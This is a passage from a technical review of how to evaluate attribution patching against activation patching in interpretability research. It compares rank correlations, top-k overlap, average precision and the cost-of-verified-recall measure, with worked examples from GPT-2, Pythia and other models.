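According to Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Kendall proposed tau-a for measuring a ranking's accuracy against a reference, and tau-b for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. Although patching effects are a reference, tau-a seems a poor fit here because it treats a tie as missing information about which component really comes first, and inactive components have no true order. Even perfect scores would get a tau-a of only 0.57 in this example.

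Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so it is easy to break ties by index number by accident. Corsi and Urbano found that doing so inflates the measured similarity between search engines, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. For patching, the clearest solution is to leave out the components that can't have an effect and report how many there were.

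### Direct contributions in reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports some of the lowest rank correlations between a cheap attribution and patching effects, measured in two reward models. Developers train a reward model to rate the quality of an answer with a single number, then use it to train language models. The model computes this reward by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed vector of weights. Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, the reward can be split into one direct contribution per component. The cheap attribution is the difference between a component's contributions for two answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they didn't.

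Nadaf measured the patching effects by running the model on the preferred answer and replacing one component's activations with those from the other answer. Each model had 64 components, an attention output and an MLP output in each of 32 layers. Patching all of them took about 30 minutes per pair of answers, compared with ten seconds for the contributions. The table gives Spearman's rho between the absolute contributions and the absolute effects, for one pair of answers in each category.

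| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

The highest value is 0.125, well below 0.3. Three of the four negative values have p-values below 0.05. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the three components with the largest contributions are the MLPs of the last three layers, while the three with the largest patching effects are the first two MLPs and the first attention layer.

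Most of this disagreement can't count as evidence against AtP, because a direct contribution is a different quantity from a patching effect. Suppose an early component writes a value of 1 into the residual stream in a direction orthogonal to the reward weights, and a later component multiplies this value by 3 and adds the result to the reward. The early component's direct contribution is 0, but its patching effect is 3. AtP would also give 3, since the gradient passes through the later component. The calculation is linear, so the difference between the direct contribution and the patching effect isn't due to approximation error.

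The way Nadaf lines up the answers may add to the disagreement. The two answers contain different words and usually differ in length, and the patch copies activations position by position up to the end of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activations, and the reward depends directly on that token alone. This might explain why late MLPs had patching effects near zero. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate for a patched component, but only a normalisation step and the reward weights come after the last MLP. Patching Skywork's first MLP, by contrast, changed the reward by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness. An effect that large probably means the patch disrupts the model's processing of the answer in general.

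On the correctness pair in ArmoRM, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while Spearman's rho was 0.125 and not significantly different from zero. Nadaf attributes the gap to single extreme components among the 64, which would support the ordering view's objection to Pearson correlation. But if one component has by far the largest contribution and by far the largest effect, the attribution correctly identifies the component a researcher would most want to know about, and Spearman's rho gives that component no more weight than any other. Nadaf doesn't list the leading components for this pair, so we can't tell which correlation is more misleading.

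### Rank correlation in two robot models

In both robot models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, Spearman's rho was close to the Pearson correlation. Rho was 0.972 and Pearson 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, and they were 0.097 and 0.089 for π0.5. AtP's errors in π0.5 weren't only a distortion of scale, since that would have left the order intact.

Wulff and Cangelosi then repeated the comparison with the same attribution method but without the instructions with reversed direction words, for which AtP had given several layers the wrong sign. Spearman's rho for π0.5 rose from 0.097 to 0.251, while the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.089 to 0.097. They interpret these results as better agreement about order but not about size.

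They don't give the number of points in each correlation, but the reported p-values correspond to about 98 for GR00T and 63 for π0.5 (54 without the reversed directions). That would fit one point for each pairing of a layer with a type of altered instruction, given seven types, 14 layers of GR00T and nine of π0.5. If the 54 points are independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.251 runs from about −0.02 to 0.49. The rise is therefore weak evidence of any agreement about order, and expressing it as a ratio exaggerates it because the starting value was close to zero.

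If the points do combine layers with instruction types, the 0.972 for GR00T is also harder to interpret. An empty instruction might have larger effects than a synonym at every layer. Scores that captured this difference could produce a high correlation even if they ordered the layers badly within each instruction type. A correlation for each type would show whether AtP ranks the layers correctly.

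The choice between signed and absolute values probably matters here too. Wulff and Cangelosi appear to have kept the signs. AtP's wrongly positive scores for reversed directions in π0.5 were the largest of any instruction type, so in a signed ranking these points are near the top by AtP score and near the bottom by patching effect. In an absolute ranking they might have been fairly high on both, and leaving them out could have lowered the correlation instead of raising it.

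### When the order matters only at the top

Rank correlations weigh every pair (Kendall's tau) or difference in rank (Spearman's rho) by the same rule, wherever it occurs in the list. In a list of five, swapping the top two components lowers tau from 1 to 0.8 and rho from 1 to 0.9. Swapping the bottom two has the same effect, though few researchers would consider the two mistakes equally serious.

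Pinier and colleagues checked AtP against activation patching on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, but Spearman's rho was only 0.60. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150, so most of the disagreement in rank must have been further down the list. Pinier and colleagues conclude that AtP is good enough to select heads, but that the complete rankings aren't interchangeable.

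They also used the complete rankings to test whether heads that resemble human brain activity have larger patching effects. Across 17 models, the average Spearman correlation between brain resemblance and patching effect was 0.017. They used AtP for the replications, so errors in its ranking could have hidden part of a real relation. If AtP ranked heads as well in every model as in Llama-3.1-70B, and its errors were unrelated to brain resemblance, dividing 0.017 by 0.60 would give a rough correction. The result is only about 0.03, so their conclusion holds.

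Two measures can also disagree mainly about the highest-ranked items. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares two measures of similarity between attention heads in GPT-2 small, neither of which involves patching. Spearman's rho was between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. Selecting pairs this way automatically lowers the correlation, because it includes pairs that only one measure rates highly. Even so, the high overall correlation was little evidence that the measures would agree about which heads were most similar.

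Defenders of the ordering view can reply by giving the top ranks more weight. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, keeps Kendall's comparison of pairs but gives a pair at ranks i and j a weight of 1/i + 1/j. Without ties, the weighted tau is

τ_w = (W_C − W_D) / (W_C + W_D),

where W_C and W_D are the total weights of the concordant and discordant pairs. In the list of five, swapping the top two components now lowers tau to 0.67, and swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.90. Vigna's usual version averages the results from weighting by each of the two rankings, but it also allows weights from a reference ranking, which in patching would be the order of the measured effects. Other researchers have adapted Spearman's rho in a similar way, and *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists versions by Kaye and by Costa and Soares.

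Vigna tested the method on about four million pages of the English Wikipedia. One ranking counted the links to each page, and another used PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages. The two rankings had nearly the same pages at the top, but their ordinary tau was only 0.75, while their weighted tau was 0.95. Among pages with one or two incoming links, the ordinary tau was 0.31. Ordinary tau also overstated the agreement between two measures of how central a page is. It was 0.92, even though one measure put obscure, almost isolated pages at the top. The weighted tau was 0.28.

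Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, took a different approach with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which they designed for comparing search results. At each depth d, it takes the share A_d of the top d items that the two lists have in common, and then averages these shares with weights that decline geometrically:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d.

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights decline. With p = 0.9, swapping the top two components of otherwise identical lists gives an RBO of 0.90, and swapping the fourth and fifth gives 0.98. RBO also works when the lists are incomplete or contain different items. It runs from 0 to 1 and isn't a correlation, so reversing a list doesn't give −1.

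RBO also requires choosing how to handle ties. Webber and colleagues treat tied items as truly sharing a rank, which suits inactive components, while Corsi and Urbano add versions that correspond to tau-a and tau-b. In Corsi and Urbano's tests on real search results, breaking ties at random instead of by document ID changed RBO by more than 0.01 in 10% of comparisons.

Top-weighted measures avoid a sharp cutoff, but the researcher still has to decide how far down the list agreement matters. When Vigna made the weights decline logarithmically, the correlation between links and PageRank was 0.76, almost the same as without weights. With a quadratic decline it was 1.00, and the differences between all the sensible rankings disappeared. RBO with p = 0.9 gives everything below depth 100 a combined weight of about 0.00003. A researcher who plans to verify 1,000 neurons would need a p that makes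 the weights decline much more slowly, and that p would be wrong for someone who can verify only twenty.

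## The view that the largest effects should be found: top-k overlap and recall

When researchers claim that about twenty attention heads carry out the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they sort the model's 144 heads into members and non-members. Their claim doesn't depend on how the heads rank within either group. On the largest-effects view, the comparison should therefore measure only whether the components with the highest attribution scores also have the largest patching effects.

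Follow-up experiments, too, often depend on which heads are in the top k rather than on their order. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 125 top-ranked heads of Llama-3.1-70B, the order of those heads did not affect the resulting accuracy. A researcher who studies the attention patterns of the top twenty heads by hand will look at all twenty, whatever their order. If AtP put the 3,000th head in 4,000th place, neither experiment would change. That is why Pinier and colleagues could use AtP to select heads in other models, despite its Spearman's rho of only 0.60.

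### Precision, recall and chance

Let T be the set of the k components with the largest patching effects, and S a shortlist of the m components with the highest attribution scores, both by magnitude. Then

precision = |T ∩ S| / m and recall = |T ∩ S| / k,

where |T ∩ S| is the number of components in both sets. Precision is the share of the shortlist that belongs to the top k, and recall is the share of the top k that is on the shortlist. If the shortlist also has length k, the two are equal, and researchers usually call the result top-k overlap. A shortlist of 20 heads that contains 15 of the top 20 has a precision and a recall of 75%.

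Precision and recall differ when a researcher uses a longer shortlist to find the same top 20 heads. If a shortlist of 40 contains 19 of the top 20 by patching effect, recall is 95% but precision is 47.5%. Precision can't exceed 50% here, even with perfect scores, because 20 of the 40 heads must be from outside the top 20. A researcher who plans to verify the whole shortlist can accept that. Top-k overlap is the right figure for someone who publishes the top 20 by score without verifying them, since they don't search a longer shortlist.

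An overlap has to be compared with what chance would give. A random choice of k components out of N contains, on average, a share k/N of the top k. For the top 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this is 14%, and for the top five it is 3.5%. For the top 20 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B it is 0.4%. An overlap of 50% is therefore a slightly better result in the larger model, and it would be worthless for the top 72 heads of GPT-2 small, where chance alone gives 50%. A researcher can allow for this by rescaling the overlap to

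(overlap − k/N) / (1 − k/N),

which is 0 for an average random choice and 1 for a perfect one. With an overlap of 50% on the top 20, it gives 0.42 for GPT-2 small and 0.50 for Llama-3.1-70B.

### The choice of cutoff

The main objection to top-k overlap is that k is arbitrary. Even for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which researchers have studied more than most, Zhang and Wang call 20 heads the canonical boundary, mark 23 heads as known members in one figure and also report overlap for the top 26. The choice of k can change the result a good deal. On GPT-2's greater-than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year, they find that AtP's overlap is 70.1% for the top five heads, 51.7% for the top ten and 49.1% for the top 20. On the indirect-object task, the overlap rises with k instead. If a paper reports only one k, that value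 may favour the method being tested, either by chance or because it was chosen for that reason.

Top-k overlap also doesn't show how serious an error is, which matters when heads are nearly tied at the cutoff. Suppose the heads ranked tenth and eleventh have effects of 0.101 and 0.100, and AtP swaps them. Top-ten overlap falls to 90%, although the swap makes no practical difference. It would also be 90% if AtP had left out the head with the largest effect and included one with no effect.

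A researcher can handle near-ties by measuring how much of the effect a shortlist captures. This means adding up the magnitudes of the k shortlisted components' true effects and dividing by the same sum for the true top k. Swapping the two nearly equal heads would barely lower this figure. In the made-up model with five effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a five-component shortlist that misses only the largest has an overlap of 80% but captures 67% of the effect.

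Which heads near the cutoff make the top 20 also depends on the prompts. To measure this, a researcher can split the prompts in half, rank the heads by activation patching on each half, and compare the two top-20 lists. If the lists share only 17 heads, an AtP overlap of 85% is about as good as activation patching on a fresh sample of prompts would give.

Top-k recall can also be too close to its maximum to show which method is better. Zhang and colleagues found it nearly perfect both with and without their correction.

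### Recall curves and average precision

Top-k overlap counts a head ranked just below the cutoff the same as one ranked last. If a 20-head shortlist contains 19 of the top 20 heads, overlap is 95% whether the missing head ranks 21st or last. Defenders of the largest-effects view can reply by plotting recall against shortlist length, which shows how much longer the shortlist must be to include the missing head.

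Average precision condenses a similar comparison into one number. For each of the k components with the largest effects, it takes the precision of the shortlist that ends at that component, and then averages the k results:

average precision = (1/k) Σ |T ∩ S_r(i)| / r(i),

where the sum runs over the components i in T, r(i) is component i's rank by score, and S_r(i) contains the components down to that rank. Suppose 19 of GPT-2 small's top 20 heads are in the first 19 places. If the remaining head is 27th, average precision is 0.987, and if it is 144th, average precision is 0.957. The statistic therefore distinguishes the two cases, though less clearly than a recall curve would. It also still needs a k, because the researcher must decide how many components count as important.

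Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for every shortlist length. The better-known alternative, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of unimportant components that the shortlist includes. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen important component has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so random scores give 0.5 on average.

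When important components are rare, a ROC curve can look favourable even when precision is low. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with a classifier that finds 60% of the positive items and wrongly includes 40% of the negative ones. In a set of ten positives and ten negatives, it selects six positives and four negatives, a precision of 60%. In a set of five positives and 15 negatives, it selects three positives and six negatives, a precision of 33%. Both sets give the same point on the ROC curve, because the true positive rate is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives.

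The gap can be far wider for neurons. Suppose that in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the 20 with the largest effects rank 11th, 22nd, 33rd and so on down to 220th by score. The area under the ROC curve is 0.993, which looks almost perfect. Average precision is only 0.09, and top-20 overlap is 5%, because the 20 highest-scoring neurons include only one of the right ones. The ROC figure correctly reflects that the top 220 neurons by score, just 1.5% of the layer, include all 20, but ten out of every eleven neurons in that group are not among the 20. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends precision-recall curves when a user with limited resources has to work through everything a system selects, as a researcher verifying a shortlist does.

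However, precision depends on how rare the important components are, which makes it hard to compare between models. Suppose a shortlist contains 18 of the top 20 heads and 1% of all the others. Its precision is 83% in a model with 384 heads, but 26% in one with 5,120. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the ROC curve stays the same when the ratio of positives to negatives changes. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating the two ROC rates on a test set and using them to calculate the precision-recall curve for the ratio expected in practice. For AtP, this would mean assuming that a large model has the same rates as a small one, where researchers can check them.

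McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the rarity of positives does not by itself make precision-recall curves the better choice, contrary to common belief. Swapping a positive item with the negative item ranked just above it raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises the precision-recall area more the higher up the swap happens. For example, if the only two important components rank 2nd and 101st, average precision is 0.26. Moving the first up one place raises it to 0.51, while moving the second up one place leaves it at 0.26.

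McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes are harmful. If missing a positive does much more harm than a false alarm, they argue, a measure should increase most when mistakes at low scores are corrected, and average precision increases least for those. But their argument concerns corrections that move an item by one place in the ranking. Average precision would more than double, to 0.58, if a better method moved the second component from 101st to 3rd.

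### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang tested whether a more accurate estimate also improves the choice of top heads. They correct AtP by adding the largest term it leaves out, so the new score is

gᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

H is far too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only the product Hδᵢ, which a program can get by multiplying the gradient by δᵢ and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. The corrected score can overshoot when a patch changes an activation a lot, so Zhang and Wang also tried dividing the patch into five equal steps and applying the correction at each one.

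Their main statistic is the top-5 relative error. It is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest patching effects, divided by the range of the true effects:

(1/5) Σ |Δᵢ − gᵢ| / (max Δ − min Δ).

They computed it for attention heads, with the log probability of the right answer as the output score. To make the contrasting prompts, they swapped a name in the indirect-object task and put a random token in a fixed early position in the other two tasks. The table gives some of the results.

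| Model | Task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 | Greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
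| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the indirect-object task, the five-step correction removes most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. In that model, the one-step version overshoots and more than doubles the error. Neither version helps much on factual completion.

Curvature may not cause all of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time. With enough steps, this method should converge on the exact patching effect. But for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. If more steps don't help, some of the error probably has another source, such as rounding or a mismatch between how the scores and the reference effects were computed. The same may be true of the 61% for Gemma-2-9B.

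Top-5 relative error measures how accurately a method estimates the sizes of the five largest effects, not whether a shortlist would contain them. In the made-up model with five non-zero effects, the method that halves every effect picks out the right five components but has a top-5 relative error of 30%, while the method that misses the largest effect has an error of only 20%. The statistic also ignores false positives, because a head with a small effect and a huge score isn't among the five components included. It has no fixed reference point either, since giving every component a score of zero would produce an error of 60% in this model but only 20% in a model where a single component had all the effect.

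### Global order and membership

Zhang and Wang also measured rank agreement and top-k overlap directly. For plain AtP, Kendall's tau over all heads ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. The correction changed tau by at most 0.015, but on the greater-than task in GPT-2 it raised the overlap of the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. These percentages must be averages over the 200 prompts, because the overlap on a single prompt can only be a multiple of 20%. They correspond to 3.5 of the top five heads for plain AtP and 4.2 for the corrected scores. Zhang and Wang conclude that the correction helps mainly by changing which heads near the cutoff are included, and that it hardly changes the global order.

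This comparison takes its tau values from the one-step version of the correction and the 83.2% from the five-step version. The one-step version raised tau from 0.687 to 0.689 and the overlap only to 72.5%. The five-step version may have improved the global order more, but Zhang and Wang give no tau for it.

The indirect-object task in GPT-2 is a cleaner example because both of its figures come from the one-step version. The main change concerns the layer 4 head that Zhang and Wang label L4H11, which was the earlier example of a false negative.

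| Method | Effect or score of L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| AtP | 0.174 | 27 |
| AtP with one-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The corrected score is only about half the true effect, so it is still a poor estimate on the effect-size view. But a researcher who shortlists 15 heads would find L4H11 only with the correction.

The correction is 1.32 times the original score. Zhang and Wang treat any ratio above 0.3 as a sign that the score is unreliable, so this head can also be flagged before anyone patches it. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of the components. Its recall was 89% for scores that were wrong by more than half, but its precision was only 36%.

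The next table compares the top-k overlap of plain and corrected scores on GPT-2's indirect-object task. The last two rows follow from the overlaps and L4H11's ranks.

| | Top 10 | Top 15 | Top 20 | Top 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, AtP | 80% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Overlap, corrected scores | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest list with all k heads, AtP | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Shortest list with all k heads, corrected scores | 12 | 15 | 20 | 26 |

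An overlap of 95% on the top 20 heads means that AtP missed one. It must be L4H11, which belongs in the top 20 but ranks 27th by AtP score. L4H11 is also the only head AtP misses in the top 15 and the top 26, so the improvement at all three cutoffs comes from that one head. The correction must have brought a different head into the top ten, because L4H11 only rises to 12th.

The last two rows show how much the gain depends on the number of top heads needed. Someone who needs the top ten can search 12 heads instead of 27, while someone who needs the top 26 can search only one fewer.

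The change could hardly have affected Kendall's tau. L4H11 passed 15 heads when it moved from 27th to 12th. Even if that had corrected the order of all 15 pairs, tau would have risen by only 0.003, because there are 10,296 pairs in total. With all the other heads included, tau fell from 0.568 to 0.567. On the ordering view, the correction was useless here, although it moved one of the ten most important heads onto any shortlist of 12 to 26 heads.

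The gain in membership looks less general on another of Zhang and Wang's measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG gives a head at position i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1) if it belongs to the true top k, then divides the total credit by the highest possible total. Their published values fit a version in which all members of the top k count equally, so a value of 1.000 means that the first k heads are the true top k. They calculated NDCG after averaging the magnitude of each head's scores over the prompts.

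By this measure, plain AtP already identified the correct top five in five of seven combinations of model and task. One of these was Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where tau was only 0.35. This is good evidence that a method can get the top five right even when its overall ranking is poor.

The one-step correction was tested on six of the seven combinations. It improved the top five in one, left it unchanged in two and made it worse in three. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, plain and corrected scores both recovered all of the top ten and 19 of the top 20. This conflicts with the overlaps in the table above, which could be due to a different set of prompts or a different way of averaging over them.

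Averaging over prompts can change which method scores better. For Pythia-410M on the greater-than task, the one-step correction raised the average top-five overlap on individual prompts from 76.0% to 80.4%. In the ranking averaged over prompts, however, plain AtP had all five heads right and the corrected scores had four. The correction would therefore help with studying single prompts but would be slightly worse than plain AtP for finding the five heads that matter most on average.

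## The view that follow-up checks should be few: the cost of verified recall

Zhang and Wang's correction saves 15 patched runs for a researcher who wants the top ten heads in GPT-2, but the correction itself takes compute. Someone who takes the follow-up view adds that to the compute for the patched runs and prefers the method with the lowest total.

This view is based on how researchers use the scores. When they verify a shortlist, as Kramár and colleagues propose, measured effects replace the estimates, which removes errors in size, but errors in order can require extra runs. If AtP swaps the second and third components, someone who wants the top two has to patch three, while someone who wants the top three needs no extra runs. Researchers can count the runs each error adds instead of deciding how steeply the weights in a rank correlation should decline.

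Correlation and recall also don't account for a method's compute. Exhaustive activation patching scores perfectly on both, however long it takes, because it is being compared with itself. Measuring total compute puts exhaustive patching, AtP and gradient-free methods on the same scale.

The follow-up view also affects how researchers design the scores. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true effect as the magnitude of its average effect across prompt pairs, but they score it by averaging the magnitudes of its estimated effects. If a head has effects of 0.5 and −0.5 on two pairs, its true effect is 0, but its score is 0.5 even if AtP is exact on both pairs. This is a serious error on the effect-size view, but on the follow-up view it only adds one unnecessary check per pair. Kramár and colleagues accept it because averaging signed estimates might wrongly cancel positive and negative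 values and leave an important component near the bottom of the list.

### Counting passes until the top K are found

Kramár and colleagues call their measure the cost of verified recall. They first compute a score for every component and record how much compute this takes, in forward passes. They then sort the components by absolute score and patch them one at a time in that order. For each K, they record the total number of passes spent by the time they have measured all K of the largest true effects. In symbols,

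C(K) = E + max r(i),

where E is the cost of estimation, r(i) is component i's rank by score, and the maximum is over the K components with the largest effects. With a set of prompt pairs, verifying a component means patching it on every pair, and they give the cost per pair.

In the following made-up example, the components with the four largest effects have score ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 50. The table leaves out the compute needed for estimation.

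| K | Score rank of the K-th largest effect | Runs needed for the top K | Runs with a perfect order | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |

The relative cost is the number of runs divided by K. If we exclude the runs used for estimation, it equals the reciprocal of the precision of the shortest list that contains the top K. For example, if the shortest list that contains the top four has 50 items, its precision is 8% and the relative cost is 12.5.

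Kramár and colleagues plot C(K) against K on logarithmic axes. A perfect order that took no compute to produce would trace the diagonal, where C(K) = K. No method can go below the diagonal, because each of the K components needs its own run. As K increases, the curve never falls. It stays flat when the researcher has already patched the next component and jumps at a false negative. For the GPT-2 heads, AtP's curve (excluding the compute used for estimation) jumps to 27 at K = 7, the true rank of L4H11, and stays there through K = 26. Over that range, the relative cost falls from 3.9 to 1.04, because the same 27 runs find more of the heads the researcher wants.

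### A single number for the whole curve

To compare methods at a glance across models, Kramár and colleagues reduce each curve to a weighted geometric mean of the relative costs:

exp[ Σ (1/K) ln(C(K)/K) / Σ (1/K) ].

A perfect order that takes no compute to estimate scores 1. The summary number is a geometric mean because the costs can differ by several orders of magnitude. Weights of 1/K give small and large shortlists similar importance. The weights add up to 2.8 for K from 1 to 9, and to 2.3 both for K from 10 to 99 and for K from 100 to 999. With equal weights, the last group would count 100 times as much as the first. On logarithmic axes, the area between the curve and the diagonal is proportional to the logarithm of the summary number.

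In the example with four components, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 2.08. The logarithms of the relative costs are 0, 0.405, 0 and 2.526. Their weighted sum is 0.834, and dividing by 2.08 gives 0.400, so the summary number is about 1.49. Finding the top two components takes 1.5 times as many runs as a perfect order would, but finding all four takes 12.5 times as many. A reader who saw only the summary number might think the method needs just half as many runs again in both cases. If the fourth component were at rank 500 instead of 50, finding all four would take 125 times as many runs as a perfect order, but the summary number would rise only to 1.97.

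Including the compute used for estimation has the opposite effect on the summary number. AtP takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting its backward pass as two. Adding four passes to every cost in the example raises the summary number from 1.49 to 4.58. Most of the increase comes from K = 1, where the relative cost rises from 1 to 5. At K = 4, it rises only from 12.5 to 13.5.

### The 2024 benchmark on Pythia models

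Kramár and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to test AtP and several alternatives on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They treated neurons and attention components separately. Each attention head counted as four components at each position: its query, key, value and output. The query and key determine where the head reads from, and the value is the information it reads.

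| Prompts | Number of pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country of a city, Barcelona against Beijing | 1 | Neurons |
| The indirect-object sentence about the bar | 1 | Attention |
| Two unrelated passages of ordinary text | 1 | Both |
| Indirect-object sentences with six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choose "a" or "an" before a noun | 100 | Neurons |

They included the unrelated passages because the first two pairs might make AtP look too good. The two prompts in each of those pairs differ in only one or two respects, so patching disturbs a fairly specific part of the model's computation.

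The simplest alternative to AtP is to patch components in random order. Finding the top K of N components this way takes K(N + 1)/(K + 1) runs on average, or about N/2 runs for K = 1 and 0.91N for K = 10. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons, so the seven input positions of the city prompt contain about 5.2 million neurons. Finding just the most important one would take about 2.6 million runs on average.

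Patching several components at once can reduce this number. In Kramár and colleagues' Blocks method, the researcher divides the components into random groups, patches each group as a whole, and then individually patches the members of the groups with the largest effects. If only one of 10,000 components had an effect, finding it with 100 blocks of 100 would take 100 runs to test the blocks and at most 100 more inside the right one. Their Hierarchical method uses groups within groups. If the researcher splits each group into three, nine levels are enough for 10,000 components, so the search takes 27 runs, three at each level. They chose three because, for a single important component, the number of runs is proportional to B/ln B for groups of B, which is smallest at three among whole numbers.

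Subsampling patches many random sets of components, and each component has a 1% or 3% chance of being in a given set. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Each run can use a different prompt pair, so the total number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. All three methods assume that the effects of components roughly add up. For instance, if two components in a block have opposite effects, the block may appear unimportant, and the researcher may not search it until much later.

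For sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues also improved on the random order. Their method patches every component on one pair, fully verifies the most promising ones, then patches the rest on another pair, and so on. With 120 pairs, each round fully verifies one in 120 components, so verification uses about as much compute as the search for candidates. The method works well for components with large effects on many of the pairs.

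AtP did clearly better than all of these alternatives, which did better than brute-force patching. AtP*, the improved version, did better still on the two single prompt pairs. It corrects the scores of queries and keys and makes additional backward passes to catch effects that cancel out. Both methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages than on those pairs, which suggests that their success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues graph the compute each method needed for complete recall in every model and setting.

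The additional backward passes helped less on the sets of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair and matters less in an average over many. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend different versions for different purposes:

| Prompts | Attention components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | AtP* | AtP* |
| Set of pairs | AtP with the correction for queries and keys | Plain AtP |

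They are less sure that AtP works for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. If ordinary patching takes too long there, they suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and Subsampling for a set of pairs.

The comparison, if anything, favored the alternatives to AtP and AtP*. AtP and AtP* have no settings to tune, but for subsampling and the two methods that use groups, Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, numbers of levels and sampling rates and kept the settings with the lowest summary number. They used that same number to compare these methods with AtP, and the tuned methods still did worse. The choice of measure is less neutral between AtP and AtP*, because AtP* requires extra computation upfront.

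### Complete recall and 90% recall

C(K) depends only on the lowest-scored of the K components with the largest effects, so one bad false negative can make a good method look very poor. Suppose a method puts the components with the nine largest effects in the first nine places and the component with the tenth-largest in 500th place. Finding all ten takes 500 runs, but finding 90% of them takes nine.

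Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with a recall target of 90% for the city prompt and the sentence about the bar, again on Pythia-12B. They conclude that the false negatives that made AtP* need many follow-up checks at 100% recall were a small minority of the important components. This makes AtP* look better for a researcher who wants most of the important components for further study, but it is less reassuring for one who has to know that nothing important is missing.

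With the lower target, all of the top K also count equally. Suppose the component in 500th place has the third-largest effect instead of the tenth-largest, and the other nine still fill the first nine places. If the target is rounded up to a whole number of components, the researcher has to find all of the top nine, which takes 500 runs. For the top ten, any nine are enough, so the number of runs drops back to nine. The curve for 90% recall can therefore fall as K increases, and needing few runs at K = 10 doesn't mean that the researcher has found the three largest effects.

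### Upfront cost and the choice of weights

AtP* makes an additional backward pass for each layer, which takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results can cut the work by about half. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, this would still take about as much compute as 37 forward passes, compared with about four for plain AtP.

A made-up example shows how such a difference affects the summary number. One method takes four passes upfront and ranks 1,000 important components correctly, except that it puts the 200th in 10,000th place. The other takes 40 passes upfront and makes no mistakes.

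| K | Passes, cheap method with one false negative | Passes, expensive method with a perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 14 | 50 |
| 100 | 104 | 140 |
| 200 | 10,004 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 10,004 | 1,040 |
| Summary number | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The method whose attributions take less compute has the better summary number because it saves 36 passes at small K, where the weights are large. But a researcher who wants the top 200 components would save almost 9,800 passes with the other method. In the actual benchmark, AtP* also had a worse summary number than the version without the additional passes, although the full curves showed that AtP* avoided some false negatives.

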